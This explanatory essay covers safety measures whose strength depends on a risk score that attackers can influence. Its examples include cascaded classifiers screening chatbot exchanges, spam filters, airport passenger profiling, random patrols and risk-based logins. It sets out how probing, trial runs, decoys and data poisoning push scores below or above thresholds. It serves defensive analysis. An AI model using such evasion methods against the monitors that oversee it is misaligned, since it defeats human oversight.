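# Safety measures whose strength depends on a signal the adversary can influence

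## How a risk estimate comes to decide the level of protection

Many safety measures use an estimate of risk to decide how heavily to protect against each input. A bank's software scores each payment and holds back those with high scores. Airport screeners have singled out passengers by profile for a fuller search. Some chatbot companies run every exchange past a small, cheap model and pass the doubtful ones to a larger one. Such measures share a weakness, since anyone who can change the estimate can change how much protection they face.

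The risk estimate is the *signal*. It may be a score, a class, a test result or a count, and it often comes from a *classifier*, a program (usually a trained model) that assigns inputs to categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". A *response rule* turns the signal into a level of protection, usually with a threshold. For example, a human reviewer might examine payments that score above 0.7, while those below go through after a routine check. That routine check is the *floor*, the protection that applies even when the signal is "safe". Sending an input to the stronger, more expensive check is *escalation*, and the share of all inputs that receive it is the *flag rate*. A harmless input that the signal marks as risky is a *false positive*.

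Designers let a risk estimate set the level of protection because the strong check is scarce. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to guard stadiums and similar places, notes that running the sensors is usually a small fraction of an inspection's cost. Most of the money and time goes into thoroughly searching the few people and items that look suspicious. Computing power can run short just as inspectors' hours can.

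The other reason to reserve strong checks for risky cases is their effect on harmless users. Almost everyone at a checkpoint is innocent, so almost every strong check falls on an innocent person, and in some settings that does more damage than a missed attack. Losing a job offer to the spam folder, for example, may be far worse than receiving a junk message. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) ran a spam-filter experiment in which the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam message through.

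A defender can also choose the level of protection without a signal. Uniform checking treats every input the same, so an attacker has no signal to influence, but the defender must either run the strong check on everything or accept the weak one. Random checking selects inputs for the strong check by chance. An attacker who knows the exact odds still cannot improve them, unless the selection is visible early enough to back out. However, nearly all of the strong checks go to inputs that nobody had any reason to suspect.

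### A worked example

Suppose that 100,000 inputs pass a checkpoint and 100 of them are attacks. The weak check catches 30% of the attacks it meets and the strong check catches 90%. The staff can give the strong check to 10,000 inputs, a flag rate of 10%. (All the numbers are invented.)

If the staff choose at random, about 10 of the 100 attacks get the strong check, which catches 9. The other 90 get the weak check, which catches 27, so random selection catches 36% of the attacks.

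Now suppose a score chooses the 10,000 inputs and flags 80% of naive attacks, those whose authors ignore the score. The strong check gets 80 attacks and catches 72, and the weak check gets 20 and catches 6, so together they catch 78%. The main argument for scoring is that staff choosing inputs at random would have to give the strong check to 80,000 of them, instead of 10,000, to match that rate.

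An attacker who fully controls the score makes every attack look safe, so all 100 attacks get the weak check, and 30 of them fail. The reviewers still do 10,000 strong checks, all on harmless inputs.

| Who gets the strong check | Attacks that meet it, of 100 | Attacks caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30 |
| A random 10% of inputs | 10 | 36 |
| The top 10% by score, naive attackers | 80 | 78 |
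| The top 10% by score, attackers who control the score | 0 | 30 |
| Everybody, at ten times the capacity | 100 | 90 |

One formula produces every row. If *p* is the probability that an attack gets the strong check, the share caught is 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.3)*p*, or 0.3 + 0.6*p*. Under random selection, *p* equals the flag rate, 0.1, so scoring does better than random selection only when *p* > 0.1. Against an *adapted attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence, scoring therefore does better only if it still flags such attacks more often than the flag rate.

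That condition does not depend on the 30% or the 90%. Improving the strong check therefore does not fix a score that attackers can push below the threshold; it only widens the gap in protection between inputs that reach the check and those that don't. A good record on old attacks does not establish *p* for people who are trying to fool the score, because the 80% in the example describes people who were not. Measuring *p* for those who are requires deliberately attacking the system.

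Real attacks are a mix of adapted and naive ones. Suppose a share *a* of the attacks is fully adapted, so that the score never flags them, and the rest are naive. Scoring then catches a fraction 0.78 − 0.48*a* of all attacks, which is more than the 36% caught by random selection as long as *a* is below 0.875. The threshold is this high because scoring catches 42 percentage points more of the naive attacks than random selection does (78% against 36%) and only 6 points fewer of the adapted ones (30% against 36%), so it takes seven adapted attacks to offset the gain from one naive attack. It is therefore unsurprising that the pattern is common, and a defender who mostly faces naive attackers is right to use it.

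The 87.5% figure counts all attacks equally, but people who study a defence may well be the ones who can do the most harm. If an adapted attack does ten times the damage of a naive one, scoring loses its advantage in damage prevented once about 41% of attacks are adapted. If it does a hundred times the damage, that threshold falls below 7%. The 87.5% figure is reasonable for a payment company that loses similar sums to either kind of fraudster, but probably not for someone guarding against one rare catastrophe.

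The mix of naive and evasive attacks also changes over time. In the example, a naive attack succeeds 22% of the time and an attack that evades the score succeeds 70% of the time. If success is worth $1,000, evasion is worth up to $480 to the attacker, so anyone who can manage it for less has a reason to switch. When somebody publishes a cheap way to evade the score, the share of evasive attacks can jump within days. Dalvi and colleagues describe this pattern in spam filtering. Simple statistical filters worked well at first, but spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Engineers then taught the filters to detect the padding, and the spammers switched to other methods.

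Asamov and colleagues study how to allocate inspection resources at a site with several entrances and two rings of inspection. When the defender knows how much contraband comes through each entrance, the best plan puts resources where the flow is. If the defender instead expects every attacker to watch the defences and take the weakest path, the plan maximises the lowest detection rate on any path. In one example, they multiply the flow through two of the entrances by ten. The first plan has to take account of the change, but the second stays the same because it doesn't use data on past traffic, so an adversary can't mislead it by faking that data. However, a defender who uses the second plan gives up whatever could have been gained from attackers who do not adapt.

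### Pushing the signal down and pushing it up

The attacker discussed so far lowers the signal to face only the minimum check. Someone can also raise the signal and use the strong check itself to cause harm.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) separates integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs through as false negatives, from availability attacks, which cause trouble through false positives. Its example of an availability attack is an unscrupulous merchant who gets a competitor's sales traffic blocked as if it were a network intrusion. The merchant doesn't need to get anything past the filter, because the harm comes from the defender's own system blocking a third party's traffic.

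Raising the signal can also overload the reviewers, which helps a separate attack get through. In the checkpoint example, suppose an attacker adds 10,000 harmless decoys built to look dangerous. The score now flags about 20,000 inputs, but the staff can still examine only 10,000. If they choose among the flagged inputs at random and give the rest only the weak check, 40 of the 80 naive attacks that the score flagged get the strong check. The total caught drops from 78 to 54, even though none of the attacks is disguised. Holding the unexamined inputs until a reviewer is free would restore the catch rate, but thousands of innocent people would have to wait. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but make it easier for an attack to score below it.

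The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same division in its current vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, using the terms "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown" (NIST, 2025). Under availability it lists energy-latency attacks, in which someone submits inputs that make a model use more power or time than usual. These attacks need only *query access*, the ability to send inputs and receive answers, which any customer has. If the strong check is a large model rather than a person, an attacker can use the decoy attack to run up the defender's computing bill.

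A person can exert either kind of influence during the classifier's training or after it. Barreno and colleagues call an attack exploratory if it leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for inputs that the classifier already misjudges, and causative if it corrupts the data from which the classifier learns. In one of their spam-filter scenarios, an attacker sends messages that combine spam with everyday words while the filter's owner is collecting training data. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block normal mail. A causative attack takes longer and may fail, because the filter has to be retrained on the attacker's messages, but if it succeeds, the signal is also wrong for people who never manipulated their own inputs.

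### Adversarial and strategic classification

Two lines of theory assume that using the signal changes it. Both start with a person deciding whether a better verdict is worth the effort of changing an input.

*Adversarial classification*, the older paper, by Dalvi and colleagues, describes the problem as a game. The adversary can alter malicious inputs, but each alteration has a cost. It makes the lowest-cost set of changes that gets an input classified as harmless, provided the total cost is less than a successful deception is worth. In the simplest spam scenario, a spammer can only add words. Each word costs 1 and getting a message through earns 20, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter is naive Bayes, a standard method that adds up the evidence from each word as though the words were independent.

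Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on the archive of a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages without tampering and all 481 once spammers could add words. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for tampering. For each message, it identifies the original spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into this one, and includes their probability when classifying it. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter had blocked 2. When spammers could instead replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new filter missed 164.

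The recovery from 481 to 93 came from about as favourable a test as one could design, because the prepared filter knew the spammers' costs and exact method, while the spammers believed they were facing the ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns in the word-adding scenario, the contest never settled. After retraining, the filter stopped treating the spammers' added words as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped those words, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and its performance swung between two values. It still beat the ordinary filter in every round. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and they studied instead how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to get round it.

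Strategic classification also covers people who are not criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do better, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. They have broken no rule, but the number of books no longer predicts how well pupils do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

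A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and then a player called Contestant, who knows the rule, decides whether to alter the input. Economists call a game in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game. It suits security fairly well, since a checkpoint stands in public view and an attacker can take time to study it. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance. Altering the input lowers Contestant's payoff, so Contestant does it only if the reduction is less than 2.

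Hardt and colleagues show what Jury should do for one natural family of costs, in which every possible input has a price and moving up costs the difference between the two prices (going from 50 books to 100 costs as much as 50 books). Jury can then do as well as possible with a rule that sets a minimum price. Everyone within 2 of the minimum will move up to it, so if the right cutoff is 60, Jury should set the minimum at 62. Qualified applicants between 60 and 62 then have to pay to move up too, because others would cheat if the minimum were 60. For arbitrary costs there is no such simple method, and even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general, under the usual assumption that P ≠ NP.

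In practice this means trusting each feature of an input according to how hard it is to fake, even if a more easily faked feature predicts better on old data. Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They rated the number of words as easy to change and a web address or phone number as hard to give up, since a spam message that no longer points anywhere earns the spammer nothing. A classifier built on those ratings did better than a standard one with even a little gaming, and it kept its lead when the ratings were noticeably wrong. Blending the two classifiers often gave an even better compromise. However, the gaming was simulated by computing how a rational spammer would respond, not observed in real spammers.

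Most of this theory allows two verdicts, accept and reject. Escalation adds a third. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a classifier that can decline to decide and pay for something like a manual inspection instead. In its main example, people are spread evenly along a scale from −2 to 2, those above 0 deserve acceptance, and each person is willing to fake a move of up to 1 if it wins acceptance. If the defender accepts everyone who appears to be above 0, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes their way in, and the defender misjudges a quarter of the population, a loss of 0.25. Suppose the defender instead refers everyone who appears to lie between −1 and 1, at a cost of 0.3 per case. Undeserving people would have to move by more than 1 to get above that band, so they stay where they are. Deserving people between 0 and 1 move up to 1 and are accepted. Only the quarter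 between −1 and 0 is referred, and the loss falls to 0.075.

Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the option to refer, used optimally, never leaves the defender worse off, simply because the defender can choose never to use it. Their more useful results concern when referral helps. If people can fake a move of more than 4, the whole length of the scale, referral achieves nothing and the loss is one half with or without it. When faking is moderately difficult, referral can increase faking by undeserving people. Where faking is difficult but still feasible, referral deters it, and a defender who expects gaming should refer at least as many cases as one who doesn't.

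This model assumes that each referral costs the defender the same amount however many there are, and that nobody gains from being referred. It therefore excludes the attacker with 10,000 decoys, an omission that matters for real systems. The theory supports escalation against people who push the signal down, but it doesn't address people who push it up.

### What to ask of such a measure

The signal may be open to influence by the person under assessment, a rival, or anyone who contributes training data. Their control is often partial. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker may choose every data packet a machine sends but cannot control how routers along the way change the packets' timing and order. They also note that careful hand labelling can keep an attacker from choosing the labels in a training set.

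The *cost of influence* is the money, time or effectiveness an adversary must give up to move the signal by a given amount. Lost effectiveness is easy to overlook, but it may be the most durable of the three, since better tools tend to reduce the money and time needed. For example, a spammer who deletes the link to get past the filter also defeats the purpose of the message. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes a similar case in distributed computing, where a data collector buys results from anonymous workers and announces in advance that it will reject reports that disagree too much. A dishonest worker who distorts a result too far loses both the payment and the chance to mislead, which limits the distortion even when most workers are dishonest.

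An attacker who learns whether each attempt was flagged can practise by *probing*, which means sending harmless or trial inputs to see how a measure reacts. Probing can make up for much of what the attacker does not know about the system. NIST grades attackers by knowledge, from white-box (everything about the system) to black-box (little or nothing beyond query access), and regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users. Keeping the classifier secret delays attackers somewhat, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider it robust, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) observes that people also try to game rules they cannot see. For example, a student who does not know how a college weighs applications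 may still retake the entrance test or pick easier courses.

If an attacker can easily change the signal and see it change, the only protection left is the floor, the level applied when the estimated risk is lowest. The floor is also the only part of the arrangement that a defender can improve without knowing anything about the attacker. At the imaginary checkpoint, raising the weak check's catch rate from 30% to 36% would help as much against attackers who control the score as switching to random selection. The defender could keep using the score, and the total catch rate against naive attackers would rise slightly, from 78% to 79%.

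## Airport screening that singles out passengers by profile

In 1999 the United States began to rate air passengers by risk. The Federal Aviation Administration had developed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS) with Northwest Airlines, following the advice of a White House commission on aviation security. The commission thought existing computer records could separate the great majority of passengers, who posed little or no risk, from a small minority who deserved more attention.

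The government kept the details of CAPS secret. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a student paper later published in *First Monday*, pieced together how the system worked from news reports, congressional records and interviews with airport staff. The software compared each passenger's ticket-buying history with a secret profile based on past terrorist activity and calculated a "threat index". It flagged passengers whose index was in the top 3–8% on their flight (the exact share was secret). It also flagged a few others at random, because the commission wanted to avoid singling out any one group.

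Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, flagging a passenger only meant that their checked bags went through an explosives scanner. Afterwards it could mean a search of their hand luggage and body, extra questions, a separate queue or an escort to the gate.

Passengers can tell whether staff have singled them out for extra screening. Chakrabarti and Strauss argue that a group planning an attack can therefore send its members on ordinary flights to learn which of them score low, even if it never finds out what is in the profile. A spammer has to alter a message to get it past a filter, but the group can simply choose a member whose score is already low. The profile may fail even if it correctly flags most of the group, because one unflagged member is enough to carry out the attack.

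### The probability model and the simulation

Chakrabarti and Strauss compare CAPS with a checkpoint that selects people for the closer search purely by chance. Either system can search 8% of passengers closely. They assume that the closer search catches 75% of armed terrorists, and that the basic check everyone goes through, mainly a metal detector, catches 25%. Under CAPS, random picks make up 2% of passengers and the profile selects the other 6%. An attacker's chance of arrest is the sum of three terms:

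P(caught) = 0.75 × P(random pick) + 0.75 × P(profile flag) + 0.25 × P(neither)

With purely random selection, the first term is 0.75 × 0.08 = 6%, the second is zero and the third is 0.25 × 0.92 = 23%, for a total of 29%. Under CAPS, the first term falls to 0.75 × 0.02 = 1.5%. Suppose the group sends someone who has flown unflagged so many times that the profile is certain not to flag him. The second term is then zero and the third is 0.25 × 0.98 = 24.5%, for a total of 26%. The paper describes the gap as four percentage points, but its figures give three.

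The two systems are equally good when the profile has a 6% chance of flagging the attacker. Adding the 2% chance of a random pick gives 8%, which equals the flag rate, as the general break-even condition requires.

No group can make endless trial trips, so Chakrabarti and Strauss ran a simulation to see how many it would need. They didn't know the real distribution of scores, so they tried several bell curves. In one, terrorists averaged 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30. In another, representing a much more accurate profile, the averages were 70 and 20. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of trips. In each attack, a group tried out members until one had gone unflagged the required number of times, then sent that person. The quality of the profile made little difference to the results. When the group required four unflagged trips, CAPS did worse than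 random selection. When it required six, the threat index was useless for identifying terrorists.

With the weaker of the two profiles, a cutoff that flags 6% of ordinary passengers flags about 29% of terrorists; with the sharper one, it flags about 83%. A group facing the sharper profile would have to try about six members, on average, to find one below the cutoff, instead of one or two. But anyone who has already gone unflagged several times probably scores low under either profile, so the chance of catching that person is about the same. A better profile therefore forces the group to try more people but does little to stop an attacker who has repeatedly gone unflagged. Chakrabarti and Strauss acknowledge that profiling shrinks the pool of usable recruits, but their comparison leaves out the extra people the group needs.

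### How far the assumptions hold

Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the two checks' detection rates, 75% and 25%, arbitrarily. The size of the loss depends on this choice, because the loss is the 6% of searches that the profile wastes multiplied by the 50-point difference between the rates.

By the same formula, if the profile flags 32% of attackers who don't adapt, CAPS catches 42% of them, 13 points more than random selection. A loss of three points against attackers who do adapt outweighs that gain only if they make up more than about four-fifths of all attackers. The paper's claim that profiling is "actually less secure" is therefore too broad, although it may well be right about the organised groups that worried people most in 2002.

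An unflagged trip reveals less about the next one if the screening rules change often. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a passenger's score stays the same between trips, because the Department of Justice reviewed the profile only periodically. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now screens US air passengers, later had separate rules for picking out higher-risk travellers. HSToday, a homeland-security news site, reported after a 2019 audit that officials reviewed those rules every quarter. Changing the rules each quarter would limit how long a group's knowledge stays useful, but it would not stop a group that acted quickly.

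The argument also requires a group with varied members. Chakrabarti and Strauss point to the range of people the authorities had recently linked to terrorism, among them a young Californian who fought for the Taliban and a British citizen with explosives in his shoes. In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, a reply to the paper, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) object that Chakrabarti and Strauss assume an unlimited supply of members and that each member's rating is independent of the others'. The second assumption implies that the intelligence services cannot connect one dangerous person with another. If they can, flagging one member makes them more likely to flag the rest.

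Trial trips also have to be safe for the attacker. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that the police will not arrest an unarmed traveller, however high the threat index, without a warrant or a known link to an earlier plot. This seems right for CAPS, and it is the main reason the profile was weaker than the checks around it. To test whether the basic check would detect a weapon, an attacker has to carry one, and is arrested if it is found.

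The September 11 attacks are weaker evidence for the theory than Chakrabarti and Strauss suggest. They cite press reports that the hijackers had taken the same flights beforehand, and conclude that terrorists were already using the method. But Martonosi and Barnett note that the system flagged six of the 19 hijackers on the day of the attacks, and that staff selected three more because of problems with their travel documents. All nine still boarded, because the screeners doing the closer search weren't looking for box cutters. The hijackers rehearsed, but they evidently did not use the rehearsals to assemble a team that the profile would miss. Martonosi and Barnett's explanation is that the hijackers had learned that the closer search did not threaten their plan.

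### When trial trips put an attacker off

Martonosi and Barnett extend the original model by allowing an attacker to give up. In their example, a lone terrorist attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The basic check stops him 20% of the time and the closer search 85% of the time. The profile has a 60% chance of flagging him for the closer search, and no passengers are picked at random. If he attacks without a trial trip, he succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 41%. If he takes a trial trip first, there is a 60% chance that he is flagged, sees that his chance of success is only 15%, and abandons the plan. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80% of the time. The overall chance of a successful attack is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, so the trial trip makes the public safer.

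The example is correct, but its result depends on its assumptions. Suppose the same man insisted on at least a 50% chance of success. Without a trial trip he would stay at home, and with one he would attack if he went unflagged, raising the chance of a successful attack from zero to 32%. Adding a second member to the plot also reverses the result. If the profile rates the two independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one goes unflagged, and the chance of success rises to 51%. Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, which is true if the members' ratings are closely linked or the profile is better. Whether trial trips help or hurt the defender depends on how cautious attackers are and how many people they have. Outsiders know neither, as Martonosi and Barnett admit about attackers' caution.

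### Improving the check that everyone gets

Chakrabarti and Strauss would rather spend money on improving the basic check. If it caught 40% of armed terrorists instead of 25%, random selection would catch 42.8% in total. The same improvement would raise CAPS's catch rate against a fully adapted group from 26% to 40.7%. That gain of almost 15 points is much larger than the three-point difference between profiling and random selection.

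Martonosi and Barnett reach a similar conclusion in a different way. When few passengers are picked at random for the closer search, the share of attackers caught is roughly *p* + *Ce*, where *p* is the detection rate of the basic check, *C* is the chance that the profile flags a terrorist, and *e* is how much the closer search adds to the detection rate. They guess that *p* is 20%, *C* is 50% and *e* is 30%, which gives 35%. Raising the total to 40% would take a five-point increase in *p*, since every attacker goes through the basic check, compared with ten points in *e* alone or about 17 in *C* alone. Some attackers would also give up as their odds worsened. If the lowest chance of success that attackers will accept is spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the five-point gain cuts the probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%.

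One case study in *Carnival Booth* complicates its preference for treating everyone alike. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam drove off a ferry in Washington state with explosives in his car, intending to bomb Los Angeles airport. His false papers had passed an earlier check. A customs officer, Diana Dean, thought he seemed nervous when she questioned him and ordered the search that found the explosives. Chakrabarti and Strauss count this as a success for routine questioning over profiling, and it was, but Dean also ordered the search because of a signal. Unlike a profile, that signal depended on how Ressam behaved in a live conversation while he had something to hide, which a harmless crossing could not have shown him.

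### Random selection and how far to favour high risks

Random selection was the only part of CAPS's selection process that attackers could not defeat by taking trial trips to see whether they were flagged. Making all selection random would extend that protection to every search but discard the information in the profile. A compromise is to search high-risk passengers more often while giving everyone some chance of being searched.

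*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) calculates how much more often screeners should check people who are more likely to be culprits. It assumes that the authorities are looking for a single culprit among many people and keep sampling without remembering whom they have already cleared, much as airport checkpoints do. If person *i* is the culprit with probability *pᵢ* and each check falls on that person with probability *qᵢ*, the average number of checks needed is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*. The sum is smallest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*, so someone nine times as likely to be the culprit should get three times as many checks.

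Suppose that in a group of 100 people, ten are each nine times as likely to be the culprit as any of the other 90. The ten then carry half of the total risk. If they also get half of the checks, finding a culprit among them takes 20 checks on average, and finding one among the 90 takes 180, for an overall average of 100. Picking people at random also takes 100, so profiling in proportion to risk gains nothing. The square-root rule gives the ten a quarter of the checks, which changes the two averages to 40 and 120 and lowers the overall average to 80. Proportional profiling wastes checks by screening the same innocent people repeatedly.

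Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects that the square-root rule solves the wrong problem for an airport. A terrorist with a bomb comes through once, so the authorities need to minimise the chance that he escapes the closer check on that visit. If the risk estimates are right, they can do this by checking the passengers with the highest risks. Meng gives an example with 880 passengers and 220 checks, in which 40 passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. Random selection misses him 75% of the time, the square-root rule 33.75%, and checking the 220 highest-risk passengers 15%.

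As a criticism of Press this seems decisive for a single attack, but Meng's calculation takes the risk estimates as fixed. The ranking of the rules reverses if a group can find out who belongs to the lowest-risk tier and send one of them:

| How the 220 checks are allocated | Chance of missing the terrorist if the estimates hold | Chance of missing someone sent from the lowest-risk tier |
|---|---|---|
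| All to the highest risks | 15% | 100% |
| By the square root of risk | 34% | 87.5% |
| Half to the highest risks, half at random among the rest | 36% | 86% |
| All at random | 75% | 75% |

(The right-hand column and the half-and-half row are calculated from Meng's numbers.) The two compromises lose about 20 points against a terrorist who fits the estimates, but give the lowest-risk passengers about a one in eight or one in seven chance of a closer check. The square-root rule is a reasonable hedge against trial trips, although Press did not set out to defend against them.

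Random selection protects only if passengers can't tell beforehand whether they will be picked. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, a short comment on the Statistics.com site, responded to news reports that people could read the result of the selection in the bar code of a boarding pass. It pointed out that the selection could be made at the checkpoint instead, with a pair of dice. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggest hiding the result of the profile as well. That is fairly easy for checked bags, which are sent to different scanners out of the owner's sight, but much harder for a search of the person.

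### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used random selection to choose places instead of people. They cannot staff a checkpoint on every road into the airport or send a dog team to every terminal, and an attacker can watch where they go. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that has scheduled the checkpoints since August 2007 and the dog patrols since November 2007.

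ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the police move first, by committing to a set of probabilities instead of a fixed schedule. The inputs are the chance of catching an attacker at each place, the damage an attack there would do, and how likely each type of adversary is, from petty criminals to well-funded terrorists. With three roads and two checkpoints, for example, the program might put the checkpoints on roads A and B 70% of the time, and on each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. The valuable roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the less important road C 30%. An attacker who watches for months learns these percentages but not where the police will be tomorrow. CAPS weighted its searches by who the passenger was, and a group could choose whom to send. ARMOR's weights depend on what each road leads to, which an attacker cannot change,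 so trial runs cannot shift protection away from a target.

Pita and colleagues report that three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule scored better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. They calculated both scores from the payoffs that ARMOR was built to maximise, so the comparison assumes those payoffs are right. The police had previously alternated their checkpoints in a pattern that someone could learn. They were pleased with the new system and made several arrests at its checkpoints, typically of people bringing weapons in by car, but nobody knows how many arrests they would have made under the old schedule. Officers can override the program, which warns them if their changes distort the odds.

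### Trusted travellers

Current US screening relies more on identifying safe passengers than CAPS did. Since 2009 TSA's prescreening has moved from matching names against watchlists to classifying passengers as high, low or unknown risk, according to *Secure Flight* (2014), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. In 2011 TSA introduced PreCheck, which gives low-risk passengers a lighter check. They could, for example, keep their shoes and light jackets on and leave laptops in their bags.

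GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014) describes three ways passengers could get the lighter check. Some were on approved lists of known travellers. From October 2013, TSA also scored all passengers automatically and gave the lighter check to those with good scores. The third way, Managed Inclusion, picked people at the airport, partly at random, while officers watched their behaviour and dogs or swabs checked for explosives. Random selection here led to a lighter check, the opposite of its effect in CAPS. The share of passengers who got some form of expedited screening rose from 9.6% in September 2013 to 50% in November 2014, according to *PreCheck Problems* (2015), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

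A person can't easily fake the strongest of these credentials. Applicants to PreCheck give their fingerprints, and TSA rejects anyone convicted of any of 28 offences. But a group can still put forward a member with a clean record, and boarding passes show PreCheck status openly, so the argument against CAPS also applies here. An attacker also gains more from a place in the low-risk tier than from a low score under CAPS, because it leads to a lighter check instead of the ordinary one.

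In 2014 the automatic scoring gave PreCheck status to a former member of a domestic terrorist group who had served years in prison and whose convictions included murder and explosives offences. A screening officer recognised the traveller from media coverage and told a supervisor, who let the traveller through. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) found that TSA would have rejected this person if they had applied for PreCheck. It called the scoring of unknown passengers a security vulnerability and recommended limiting PreCheck to known members of trusted groups. TSA refused, replying that the intelligence agencies would have put the traveller on a watchlist if they had seen an elevated risk, and that it used random and targeted extra checks in PreCheck lanes. The inspector general answered that absence from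 a watchlist does not make someone low-risk. Nothing in the published account suggests that the traveller tried to influence the scoring, so the error gives little confidence that the scoring would work against a group that did try.

In 2014, GAO criticized TSA for not testing the layers of Managed Inclusion together. TSA had tested each layer separately and judged it effective, but could not produce a plan for testing them in combination. By June 2016, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA had adjusted the scoring algorithm, restricted Managed Inclusion to airports with explosives-detection dogs, and developed plans to test it.

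In September 2026, TSA began letting PreCheck members who were not flying go through security at 13 airports, but it scaled the scheme back within weeks (Cooper, 2026, *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago*). The standard check has meanwhile moved closer to the lighter PreCheck one, because since 2025 ordinary passengers have been able to keep their shoes on too. After undercover tests of airport checkpoints, the inspector general's investigators questioned whether the screening technology could reliably detect threats hidden in footwear, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Any passenger could exploit such a gap, whatever their risk score.

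## Logins that ask for more proof only when they look unusual

Many online services use a record of how each customer usually logs in to decide whether a correct password is enough. They compare the network address, browser and device with those of the customer's earlier logins, and ask for a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone, only if the login looks unusual. Engineers call this risk-based authentication. Similarly, some card payments skip a check if they look normal.

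When a login looks normal, the password is the only protection, and it is a weak one. People reuse passwords, thieves trade them in bulk, and *phishing* sites trick people into entering them by imitating real sites. Two-factor authentication can require a second proof at every login, but few customers choose it. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5% on Twitter and about 4% on Facebook. Risk-based authentication protects the other customers without requiring them to turn anything on. By 2022 the national cybersecurity agencies of the United Kingdom and Australia recommended it, as did the US standards institute.

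### How the score works

Large websites ran such systems for years without publishing the details. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, carried out the first public evaluation, with data from LinkedIn. Their score multiplies one ratio for each feature of the login by a ratio for the account. With two features, the internet provider (*x₁*) and the browser (*x₂*), it is:

score = [p(A|x₁) × p(x₁) / p(x₁|u,L)] × [p(A|x₂) × p(x₂) / p(x₂|u,L)] × [p(u|A) / p(u|L)]

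Here *u* is the account, *A* means an attack and *L* a legitimate login. The terms are:

- p(A|x), the probability that a login with the value *x* is an attack, which a service can estimate from lists of abusive addresses
- p(x), the share of all logins on the site that have this value
- p(x|u,L), the share of this customer's own past logins that have it
- p(u|A), the share of all attacks that target this account
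- p(u|L), the share of all legitimate logins that belong to this account

Multiplying p(A|x) by p(x) gives a number proportional to how often attackers present the value *x*. Dividing by p(x|u,L) compares that with how often the account's owner presents it. The score is therefore high when a login's features are common among attackers and rare for the owner.

A value the customer has never used would put a zero in the denominator. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by reserving a little probability for unseen values. They reserve more for a new address from a familiar provider or country than for one from somewhere entirely new.

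Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer makes 80% of her logins through a provider that carries 20% of the site's logins, and 90% with a browser that accounts for 30%. Attacks make up 1% of the logins through that provider and 1% of those with that browser, and the account ratio is 1. The provider ratio is 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.0025 and the browser ratio is 0.01 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.0033. Multiplying the three ratios gives her usual login a score of about 0.0000083.

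Now a thief enters the account owner's password through a foreign hosting company that carries 0.5% of the site's logins, and 20% of those are attacks. The thief's browser accounts for 10% of the site's logins, and 2% of those are attacks. The owner has never used either, so the service assigns them small shares of her login history, 0.1% for the hosting company and 2% for the browser. The ratios are 0.2 × 0.005 / 0.001 = 1 and 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 0.1. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.1, which is 12,000 times her usual one. If the service asks for a second proof when the score is above 0.001, the thief has to give one.

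| Who logs in | Provider ratio | Browser ratio | Score | Second proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, as usual | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0000083 | No |
| A thief who copies nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
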